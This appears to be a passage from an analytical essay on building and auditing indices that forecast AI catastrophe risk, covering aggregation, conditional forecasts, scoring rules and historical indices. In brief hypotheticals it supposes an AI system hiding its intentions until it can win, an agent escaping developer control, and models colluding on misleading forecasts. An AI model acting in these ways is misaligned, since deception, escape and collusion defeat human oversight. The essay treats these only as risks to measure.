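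Sometimes no pooled figure is informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a study in which 22 participants who disagreed about AI discussed it at length. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Averaging the two gives 10%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%, but neither number represents either group's view. An index should report the forecasts of such groups separately. For an ordinary spread of opinion, the median is a reasonable headline figure if the index's publishers fix the aggregation rule in advance and show the mean and every individual forecast beside it.

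### If AI progresses faster or slower

AIRO also gives conditional forecasts, which assume faster or slower AI progress. Its models predict the highest score any AI model will have on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months, then forecast the risks again, assuming the score is higher or lower than predicted.

In September, the median prediction for the score on 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then assumed a score at its own 75th percentile, which it gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. This assumption raised the 2030 forecast by a factor of 1.42, which would take it from 0.47% to about 0.67%. By November, with four months left, Fable 5.2 had already scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If the score is high in March and AIRO's reading hardly moves, the institute will have to explain what offset the increase.

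LEAP's experts considered a slow-progress future, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress future, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If these were the only possible futures, the experts' overall 0.3% for 2030 would fit a 24% chance of rapid progress, since 0.24 × 1% + 0.76 × 0.08% is about 0.3%. Four fifths of the risk would then come from the less likely future. If the chance of rapid progress rose to 60%, the total would reach about 0.63%. This calculation leaves out everything between slow and rapid progress, and a group's medians don't necessarily combine this way, but it suggests that an index of this kind could double on news about the speed of AI progress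 alone.

Conditional forecasts can also connect the index to measurements. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The index's maintainers could publish a pair of forecasts like this in advance. Once a model passed the test, readers would know roughly how far the index should move, and the maintainers would have to justify any other change.

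The factor of 1.42 is less trustworthy than the 0.47% it multiplies. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that when the institute tested AI models about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters.

The other problem is that a conditional forecast doesn't isolate a cause. In Alexander's election example, Democrats may be more likely to win when the economy is already bad, so a forecast of a bad economy after a Democratic victory doesn't show that the victory would cause it. Similarly, a high score in March might come from companies rushing or governments dropping rules, and either could raise the risk for other reasons. A legislator therefore can't conclude that holding the score down would cut the risk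 by the same factor.

Forecasters could deal with this by specifying those other factors too. Ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but not for a model. The institute is using a computer strategy game to test whether models can separate causes in this way. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

### The wording of the question

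Small changes to a forecasting question can affect the answer more than large disagreements among forecasters do. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Together, these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. In the same survey, the same panel gave a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe by 2030. The answers differ about fiftyfold because of the threshold.

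This largely reconciles LEAP with the much higher figures in MIT's study of 24 AI risks. That study defined a catastrophe as $100 billion in losses or what *Prioritizing Risks from AI* calls "civilizational-scale intangible impacts." Its answer format may also have raised the figures. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to MIT FutureTech's *Severity Likelihood Heatmap*. Someone who thought a catastrophe had a 0.3% chance would have had to give the worst level a fraction of a point, and people tend to give some points to every option they are shown.

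Monetary thresholds can cover events that their writers didn't intend. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* compares questions on two forecasting sites, and one reader asked about the roughly $1 trillion effect on technology companies when the Chinese AI model DeepSeek went viral. Two of the questions didn't clearly exclude it. One was about an AI-related disaster that kills a million people or causes $1 trillion in damage before 2070, so a fall in share prices might have counted as the disaster. AIRO's lower thresholds also include economic damage, so they need a rule for such cases.

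The institute asked LEAP's experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled the rapid scenario, and the average answer was 23%. Even the institute first misdescribed this in its report as the probability of that scenario. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have given much the same answer. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

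Much of this is avoidable. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck argues that every question should be as precise as a betting contract. His example question is: if OpenAI releases GPT-7 before June 2028 without enhanced biological safeguards, what is the chance that a biological incident kills at least a million people anywhere by June 2029, with access to GPT-7 as a necessary or substantial cause? Whoever maintains an index should publish its questions in this form.

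### Models with the same sources

The four models are likely to make the same mistakes because they learned from much the same text, search the same web and come from two companies. Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the survey question about extinction or disempowerment, without giving them web access. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers.

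This agreement isn't 241 separate pieces of evidence. The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks they probably echo an average of what people have written. The agreement is also growing. The standard deviation was 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 2026 and 3.4 among later ones. An index that showed only the spread between models would therefore appear more certain each year, even if nobody had learned more about the danger.

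A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that n equally good but correlated ones are worth, where ρ is the correlation between their errors:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If we assume a correlation of 0.8 between models, four models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and 241 models to only about 1.25, so adding more models of the same kind hardly helps.

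An error shared by all four models affects changes in AIRO less than its level, as long as the error stays constant. If the models always estimate twice the true risk, the index will still rise by 50% when the risk does. But the institute replaces its models as better ones appear, which can change the error. Kauk found that the typical answer rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable. Switching to stronger models could therefore raise the index even if the risk hadn't changed. Human forecasters share sources too, but the institute can keep the same people on a panel for years, so LEAP is a useful check on AIRO's trend.

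Random variation is easier to fix. When Kauk asked each model only once, just over half of the variation in answers reflected lasting differences between models and settings, and the rest was variation between runs. Averaging five runs raised the share from lasting differences to 85%. A weekly index should average several runs and publish the variation between them, so that readers don't mistake noise for a change in risk.

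### Makers' interests and feedback

OpenAI and Anthropic profit from the technology whose danger their models estimate for AIRO, and they train those models in how to discuss it. A company might prefer a low figure before a vote on regulation, or a high one if alarming abilities impress investors. So far there is no sign that either company steers its models toward one figure. Opus 5 gave the lowest forecast for 2050, but Fable 5.1, from the same company, gave one at least three times as high. Kauk's result for expensive models is also weak evidence against the idea that developers train their flagship products to sound reassuring. It is weak because expensive models differ from cheaper ones in many other ways.

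Abaluck suggests using evaluator models of different origins and hiding from the AI companies which ones are in use. He worries that models might offer one another rewards for misleading forecasts. The stakes are much higher in his proposal than in AIRO, because a high forecast could trigger a pause in development. AIRO's choice of models would also be hard to hide, since its selection rule relies on top scores that anyone can look up. It would be simpler to add a model from a third company and one with public parameters, so that outsiders could rerun at least one of the forecasts.

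Models with web access can also find last week's reading, or a news article about it, and treat it as evidence unless the institute blocks them. Suppose each model gives last week's index a weight of 80% and its own evidence 20%. If new evidence justifies a rise from 6% to 12%, the index reaches only 7.2% in the first week and about 8.9% after three weeks. Mistakes would fade just as slowly, and the gradual changes would make the index look reassuringly stable.

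When models look at published forecasts, they can count an old reading of the index as new information, although good human forecasters also look at other people's estimates and usually benefit. The institute could block its own pages and articles that quote them, and check the search records for leaks. It could also run each model a second time without access to anybody's published forecasts. The difference between the two results would show readers how much the public figure depended on earlier figures. But search filters can't remove forecasts that a model absorbed in training. Kauk proposes testing whether models give the same answers when developers withhold published estimates from the training data, but only a developer could run that experiment at full scale.

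### An index of short-term questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus built its *AGI Readiness Index* from questions about how well prepared the world will be if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, arrives in 2030. None of the questions is about catastrophe. At a workshop in November 2024, participants came up with three questions they would ask an oracle about the world just before AGI arrived. After discussing the proposed questions, they narrowed them down to eight, on subjects such as legislation, transparency and incident reporting. By 2026 Metaculus also listed a 21-question index of how quickly society adopts AI and a 40-question index of threats to American democracy.

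The author of such an index decides how informative each question is and whether a yes would be good or bad news. The scale runs from −100 to 100, and a formula that works this way is:

index = 100 × sum of w(2p − 1) / sum of the sizes of the weights

Here p is the forecast probability of a yes, and w is the question's weight, which is negative if a yes would be bad news. Three made-up questions show how the calculation works. A law on incident reporting has a weight of 2 and a probability of 80%, so it contributes 2 × 0.6, or 1.2. A public register of safety tests, with a weight of 1 and a probability of 30%, contributes −0.4. A large developer abandoning its safety framework has a weight of −1 and a probability of 60%, and contributes −0.2. The total is 0.6 and the sizes of the weights add up to 4, so the index is 100 × 0.6 / 4, or 15. If the law's probability fell to 50%, the index would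 drop to −15.

Every question gets an answer within a few years, so people can check the forecasts, and a reader can see which question moved the index. But the index measures preparation, and governments could pass every law on the list while the danger still grew because AI had advanced faster. The weights are also as open to dispute as those of any composite index.

Forecasters can choose questions that bear more directly on the danger. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), experts on AI risk built branching sets of short-term questions whose answers would change their view of the long-term risk. Measured by how much the answers would change that view, these questions were on average about nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting platforms.

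Conditional forecasts can then replace the weights. Suppose a panel puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if an AI agent escapes its developer's control for a month before 2029, and at 1.5% if none does. If forecasters put the chance of such an escape at one in seven, the index is 2%. If they raise their estimate to 40%, the index rises to 2.9% (0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1.5%). The index is a probability of catastrophe, and the whole increase comes from a visible change in one short-term forecast.

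The 5% and the 1.5% are still judgements, and the short-term question can exclude the event it was meant to cover. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute didn't count the suspension as a yes because Anthropic had already released the models.

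## Testing accuracy before any catastrophe has happened

Two forecasters who put the yearly hazard at 1% and 0.1% disagree tenfold, but both expect next year to pass without an AI catastrophe. One gives a quiet year a 99% chance and the other 99.9%. When the year does pass quietly, the ratio of those probabilities shows how far the evidence supports the lower figure:

0.999 / 0.99 ≈ 1.009

Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely in January should think the lower one very slightly more likely in December, at odds of 1.009 to 1. The odds multiply each year, so the number of quiet years needed to reach 20 to 1 is:

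n = ln 20 / ln(0.999 / 0.99) ≈ 331

If the annual risk stayed constant, it would take about 307 years without a catastrophe to distinguish the expert panel's estimate of 0.08% from Evan Hubinger's 1.05%. But the risk will not stay constant, because AI changes every few months, so even three centuries of data would not show which estimate was right for 2026.

Evidence against very high estimates builds up faster. After 29 years without a catastrophe, the odds would be 20 to 1 in favor of an annual estimate of 0.1% over one of 10%. A single catastrophe would multiply the odds in favor of the 1% forecaster over the 0.1% forecaster by ten, offsetting about 254 quiet years.

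### Only survivors can check the record

Extinction adds a further difficulty, because nobody would be left to record it. Anyone who checks the record in 2050 will find that humanity has survived, whether the yearly hazard was 0.1% or 10%. On one view, survival is therefore no evidence about the hazard, and the likelihood ratio for each year that humanity survives is 1.

Others treat survival as ordinary evidence. In an example from the philosopher John Leslie, a large firing squad fires at a prisoner and every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss.

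This dispute hardly matters when the risk is low. Ten years without a catastrophe favor an annual risk of 0.1% over one of 1% by only 1.09 to 1, so ignoring that evidence loses very little. The dispute matters more when someone argues from a long record, for instance that eighty years without a nuclear war that killed everyone prove the danger was small.

Catastrophes that leave survivors largely avoid the problem. If an event kills a tenth of humanity, nine tenths remain to count it. Adjusting for the missing observers lowers the ratio for a quiet year only from about 1.009 to 1.008, and lengthens the wait for odds of 20 to 1 from 331 years to about 368. An index can therefore use the record for smaller disasters with little correction, but it should not rely on the record for extinction.

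### Scoring short-term questions

The keepers can test their forecasters on questions that resolve within months. A scoring rule turns each forecast into a grade once the outcome is known. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The rule is proper, meaning forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 10% can expect a score of 0.09 by saying so, and 0.10 by saying 0% or 20%.

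The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes far more. A forecast of 0% for an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses Brier scores to compare AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing benchmark. A program generates some of the questions from records such as share prices and conflict data, and the rest come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket. In early 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 points, equivalent to about a year of AI progress.

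By July, several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms, and 17 entries did so in early results on the generated questions.

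This comparison is partly indirect because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, on different questions from those the newest models answered, and adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving models with a human baseline that hasn't been updated. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned to collect new human predictions in the autumn.

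Entrants also receive the current market price for the platform questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 entrants tested by 11 August had beaten that price, after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. An entrant could therefore do very well by copying the price, but no market offers an equally trustworthy price for an AI catastrophe.

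Metaculus compares people and machines on the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that its ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 0.26 points in summer 2026, which is well within what chance could produce. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of ten.

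The best AI forecasting systems match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind these specialised systems. For ordinary questions, this is encouraging for an index like the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which relies on general models.

### How the 2022 tournament turned out

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave both short-term forecasts and estimates of catastrophic risk, so the results can show whether people with more accurate short-term forecasts tended to give higher or lower estimates of the risk. The tournament had 172 questions and 169 participants, who included superforecasters and experts on particular dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve.

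Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each had assigned to what actually happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

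The superforecasters and experts underestimated some technologies but overestimated carbon removal. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

More recent AI forecasts have erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

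Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so accuracy isn't a reason to give the experts' higher estimates of catastrophe more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between a participant's short-term accuracy and their view of any long-term risk, which means that knowing who forecast well doesn't help a reader choose between a high estimate and a low one.

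Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The participants' median forecast was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. The people who maintain an index should publish the scores of such rules beside their own, because a forecaster who always predicts "no catastrophe" will have a nearly perfect record until one happens.

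### From common events to rare ones

No one has shown that accuracy on common events carries over to rare ones, and the usual scores can hardly detect errors on rare events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does too, except that he never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the second forecaster is wrong on only one question in a hundred. To be 95% sure that the first forecaster scores better, you would need about a hundred million questions with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

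Those numbers are so large partly because the set-up has the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same questions, luck affects them equally, and about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. If every question also concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough.

Forecasting thousands of events is too much for a human panel but quite practical for AI models. The indicator's keepers could ask their models about rare events with known frequencies, such as the failure of a particular dam or the bankruptcy of a particular insurer within a year. If the models assigned a 0.5% probability to each of 4,000 such events, about 20 should happen. If only two did, the models would be exaggerating small risks. The events must be largely independent, since a thousand bank failures in one financial crisis are closer to one observation than to a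 thousand.

EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved forecasting questions on four platforms. Forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Even a perfect result on dams and insurers would not establish whether the same models can forecast AI takeover accurately, though it would show that they can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk in some areas.

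### A ladder of severity

Milder AI disasters are closer to the subject, and some are frequent enough to score forecasts against. The indicator's maintainers could publish yearly probabilities for AI-caused events that kill at least 100 people, 1,000, 10,000 and so on up to a tenth of humanity. A tenfold disagreement is much easier to settle at the lowest thresholds. If one forecaster gives a 20% chance a year and another gives 2%, about 15 years without such an event would give odds of 20 to 1 for the lower figure, and a couple of disasters would settle it in favor of the higher one.

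Asteroid researchers use the same idea. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that these researchers have observed thousands of small impacts and extrapolate from them to estimate the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen.

The extrapolation is much less reliable for AI. Suppose an event that kills 100 people has a 20% chance of happening each year. Going from 100 deaths to a billion takes seven tenfold steps. The yearly chance of an event that kills a billion people is 0.16% if each step halves the chance, but 0.009%, about a seventeenth as much, if each step cuts it to a third. A few years of data on the lowest steps could not show which is right.

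Some catastrophes might also skip the lower steps of the ladder. A system that hid its intentions until it could win would cause few small disasters first, so a good record on the lower steps might be falsely reassuring. The ladder is a better test for misuse and accidents, where small and large events are more likely to share causes. Precursor analysis can extend the test to incidents in which no one died.

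### Weighting experts by known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for deciding which experts to give more weight. Each expert answers questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn, such as how many serious software flaws a company reported last year. For each question, the expert gives a low number with a 5% chance that the truth is lower, a middle number with an even chance either way, and a high number with a 5% chance that the truth is higher.

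If an expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true answer should fall below the low number, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above the high number. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by chance, miss this pattern by at least as much as the expert being tested did. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 9 and 1 scores about 0.83. One with counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6 scores about one in a million, because 12 of the 20 answers fell outside the low-to-high ranges, when only about two should have.

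Cooke multiplies this score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges. Otherwise an expert could do well by giving ranges too wide to be informative. Experts with very poor calibration get no weight.

The method would stop an overconfident expert from pulling an AI index up or down, and it would weight experts by a test that everyone takes instead of by reputation. But 20 questions can only show whether an expert's 90% ranges contain the true answer about 90% of the time. They can't test a claim about a one-in-a-thousand event, and an expert who knows software flaws well may have no special insight into whether an AI system would seize power. The choice of questions also affects the weights. If half of the questions were about AI test scores, the 2022 tournament suggests that AI experts would gain weight and superforecasters would lose it. The keepers should therefore choose the questions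 before they know who will benefit.

### Predicting other people's answers

Reciprocal scoring lets organisers reward forecasters immediately on questions that nobody can check for decades. They pay each person for coming close to what other skilled forecasters say. If forecasters expect the others to work hard toward the truth, their best strategy is to do the same. The 2022 tournament used this method. Narayanan and Kapoor report that, in an earlier trial on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring.

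They doubt that this success extends to AI catastrophe. The method works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess one another's answers. Now that the tournament's medians are public, forecasters could start from the old median and adjust it slightly, which would narrow the spread of forecasts from one round to the next even if nobody had learned anything.

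Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other informed people's forecasts. It can show that a panel knows how those people reason, which helps catch careless answers, but it gives no evidence about whether the reasoning is correct. AI models with shared errors, for example, could predict one another almost perfectly and all be wrong. Publishing an index every week would make this problem worse by giving forecasters a new number to match.

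### The Global Health Security Index and Covid-19

The Global Health Security Index, published just before Covid-19 began to spread, faced a test that an AI index has never had. It gave 195 countries scores from 0 to 100, with higher scores for better preparation. Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, compared the scores of 36 wealthy countries with their results by mid-May 2020. A selection shows how poorly the two matched:

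| Country | Index score, 2019 | Covid-19 deaths per million by 15 May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 83.5 | 260 |
| United Kingdom | 77.9 | 495 |
| Netherlands | 75.6 | 326 |
| Australia | 75.5 | 4 |
| South Korea | 70.2 | 5 |
| Belgium | 61.0 | 768 |
| New Zealand | 54.0 | 4 |
| Slovakia | 47.9 | 5 |

Abbey and colleagues also ranked the countries on a combination of cases, deaths, recoveries and tests. The Netherlands came last, Britain second to last and the United States 32nd. Across all 36 countries, those that ranked higher on the index tended to rank lower on Covid-19 (a correlation of −0.41). The combined ranking was crude, since it gave testing as much weight as deaths and its data included an impossible recovery rate of 124% for New Zealand, but the deaths alone were enough to cast doubt on the index.

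Another study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared the index with an older assessment used by the World Health Organization. Scores on the two were closely correlated (0.82), but countries that scored higher on either had somewhat more deaths, not fewer. Two AI indices could also agree closely while both being inaccurate.

The index's makers replied that their scores measure what a country is able to do and can't predict what its government will do in a crisis. They also pointed out that the detailed results had shown weaknesses behind America's high total. The country ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government. Both points are fair, but they leave little reason to use the total. If no outcome could count against a score, its accuracy can't be tested, which is also the problem with the Doomsday Clock.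 And anyone who relied on the ranking would have missed the weaknesses shown in the details.

Judging the index in mid-2020 was also premature. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) followed 20 European countries through the pandemic. In July 2020, higher scores were correlated with more deaths (+0.52). By the end of that year there was no relationship, and by the end of 2021 higher scores were correlated with fewer deaths (−0.71). Slovakia, which had looked safe in May 2020, had one of the highest death rates by July 2021. The virus had reached some countries later than others. However, national income predicted excess deaths (deaths above the normal number) just as well as the index did.

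The index did better after two further corrections, one for age and one for undercounted deaths. Old people were far more likely to die of Covid-19, and high-scoring countries tend to have older populations. They also count deaths more completely. *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), written by a team that included some of the index's makers, corrected for both in 183 countries. It divided each country's estimated excess deaths by the number the country would have had with American death rates at each age. Before the adjustment for age, the correlation between scores and deaths was +0.11, meaning that higher scores went with slightly more deaths. After the adjustment it was −0.39, and the relationship held after allowing for income.

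However, the relationship disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. They attribute this to those estimates relying more on officially reported deaths. That may be right, but they chose to base their main result on the estimates that supported the index. Only the part of the index that covers political and social conditions predicted fewer deaths with all three sets of estimates.

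The most recent reanalysis, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), covers 59 countries. Countries with higher index scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the relationship was weaker among rich countries alone and among poorer countries alone, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. The index seems to have measured mostly how developed a country is.

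An AI index could fail in each of these ways. Its maintainers should state before any event which outcome will count as a test, when they will measure it and which corrections they will make, because researchers who made these choices after Covid-19 began found support for almost any verdict. They should also name a simple measure to compare the index with, as income was for Covid-19. They should expect careful companies to report more incidents than careless ones, just as well-prepared countries reported more deaths. Even with these steps, the test would be weaker than the Covid-19 one, because a global AI catastrophe would provide only one result, while Covid-19 provided well over a hundred national results at once.

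### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI catastrophe as research but reject them as a basis for policy. They first argue that it is illegitimate for a democratic state to limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so officials who act on a probability must be able to explain where it came from. That is a reasonable demand to make of a government that wants to ban open models, for example. But a government that leaves AI unregulated is also relying on a view of the risk. A reader who commented on the essay made a similar point, that if nobody can estimate the danger, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase it.

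Narayanan and Kapoor's essay contrasts forecasts of human extinction by AI with car insurance. Insurers can justify their estimates with records of similar drivers, though the estimates might vary by 20% depending on the records they choose. Human extinction by AI has no similar past cases, and Narayanan and Kapoor think we can learn nothing about the chance of losing control of a superintelligence from animal extinctions or the industrial revolution. Their argument is hard to dispute for extinction, but it applies less to AI-assisted cyberattacks or epidemics, which resemble events with long records.

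Forecasters can also succeed without close precedents. On Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February, 13 days before the invasion. But the forecasters could watch an army assemble, and they learned the answer within weeks.

A reliable theory could replace past cases, as physics partly does for asteroids, but AI has no such theory. Models of the pathways to catastrophe provide some structure, but their results can change more than tenfold depending on whether two safeguards are assumed to fail together.

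Only personal judgement remains, and it varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 12% or more, while half of the superforecasters put it at 0.38% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found them speculative, with no quantitative models behind them. They conclude that governments should choose policies that suit a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. This is sensible advice, but governments need to know the range to follow it, and an index would show them the range if it published the full spread of its estimates.

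The evidence from the tournament supports the claim that nobody can measure skill at forecasting catastrophes. However, tests on many rare events could catch some of the errors that the essay calls undetectable.

The essay also gives reasons to expect estimates to be too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also pushes estimates up because it penalizes a forecast that is far too low much more than one that is far too high, so someone unsure of the risk does best to report a figure near the top of their range.

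The selection of worried people is a real problem, and a panel should include members recruited for other reasons. The point about scoring is weaker. If a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the correct probability is the average, 0.505%, so a proper scoring rule rewards that answer even though it is near the top of the range on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters can also underestimate the risk. They have so far underestimated AI progress, and the expert panel's estimate of catastrophe is several times higher if progress is rapid. The essay deliberately leaves out reasons for underestimation, on the grounds that people who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof.

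Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is about how officials treat risk estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. A law that took effect whenever an index passed 1% would be open to the same confusion, and no existing test could show a court that the true figure was not 0.1%. Mandatory incident reports or better screening of DNA orders would be worth having whether the risk was 1% or 0.1%.

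## Making the index open to audit

Nobody can yet show whether an estimated yearly hazard of 0.1% is more accurate than one of 1%, but outsiders can check how an index's maintainers arrived at their figure. They need far more than the figure and a page of explanation to do so.

### What an outsider needs

The index's maintainers should freeze the definition of each event before anyone forecasts it. If they announce that a catastrophe means 800 million deaths within five years, they can't later decide that a slower famine counts. They also need dated copies of their data and code, because sources change. If a company rewrites a safety report after a forecaster reads it, an auditor who later follows the link will find a different document.

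Judgements are harder to check than calculations, since nobody can recompute an expert's estimate of 0.2%. But the index's maintainers can publish each forecaster's figure and the reasons given at the time, under a permanent pseudonym if the forecaster's employer might object. An outsider can then pool the forecasts again and see whose moved the result. For an AI forecaster, the maintainers should save the model's version, its instructions and the pages it read, so that others can repeat the forecast while the model remains available.

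The index's maintainers need to keep a log of every change. Each entry should record who asked for the change, who approved it and why, and whether the evidence or the method changed.

The Global Index on Responsible AI, which rates how well 135 countries govern AI, has most of these parts. Researchers had to support every coding decision with a public source, which the project archived (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026, *Global Index on Responsible AI*). An audit trail records comments, revisions and approvals. A public repository holds the survey data, the researchers' handbook and the scoring script, but its list of contents doesn't include the audit trail. An outsider can therefore recalculate a country's score but can't see what the reviewers changed.

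A published formula also gives critics something specific to dispute. Under this one, for example, a government using four or more AI systems that pose "unacceptable" risks, such as social scoring, loses only a tenth of its score.

The 2026 edition changed so much from the 2024 one that Adeleke and colleagues compare only matching kinds of evidence, such as whether a country has a policy on a given subject, and not overall scores. A danger index exists mainly to show a trend, so whenever its method changed, it would need to run the old and new methods side by side for a period.

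### One month's update

Suppose an index averages two estimates of the yearly hazard, one from a human panel and one from AI models. Its October reading is 0.20% and its November reading is 0.31%, so newspapers report that the danger has risen by more than half. The log shows what happened in between:

| Step | Human panel | AI models | Weights | Reading | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
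| October, as published | 0.16% | 0.24% | 50/50 | 0.20% | – |
| Correction of a mistyped October figure | 0.16% | 0.28% | 50/50 | 0.22% | +0.02 |
| November forecasts | 0.16% | 0.36% | 50/50 | 0.26% | +0.04 |
| More weight for the models | 0.16% | 0.36% | 25/75 | 0.31% | +0.05 |

New evidence accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.11 points. The outsider can check the models' saved explanations for the rise from 0.28% to 0.36%. If the explanations all cite the same new hacking test, the outsider can read that test.

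The order of the steps affects how much of the index's movement is attributed to each. If the keepers had changed the weights before entering the November forecasts, the weights would account for 0.03 points and the evidence for 0.06. The keepers should therefore fix the order in advance. It makes sense to put the change of method last, because readers can then see the 0.26% the index would have shown without it.

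### The Doing Business case

A log doesn't help much if the people in charge can bypass it. For 17 years the World Bank published Doing Business, which ranked 190 countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports the findings of WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank hired to investigate. The firm reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

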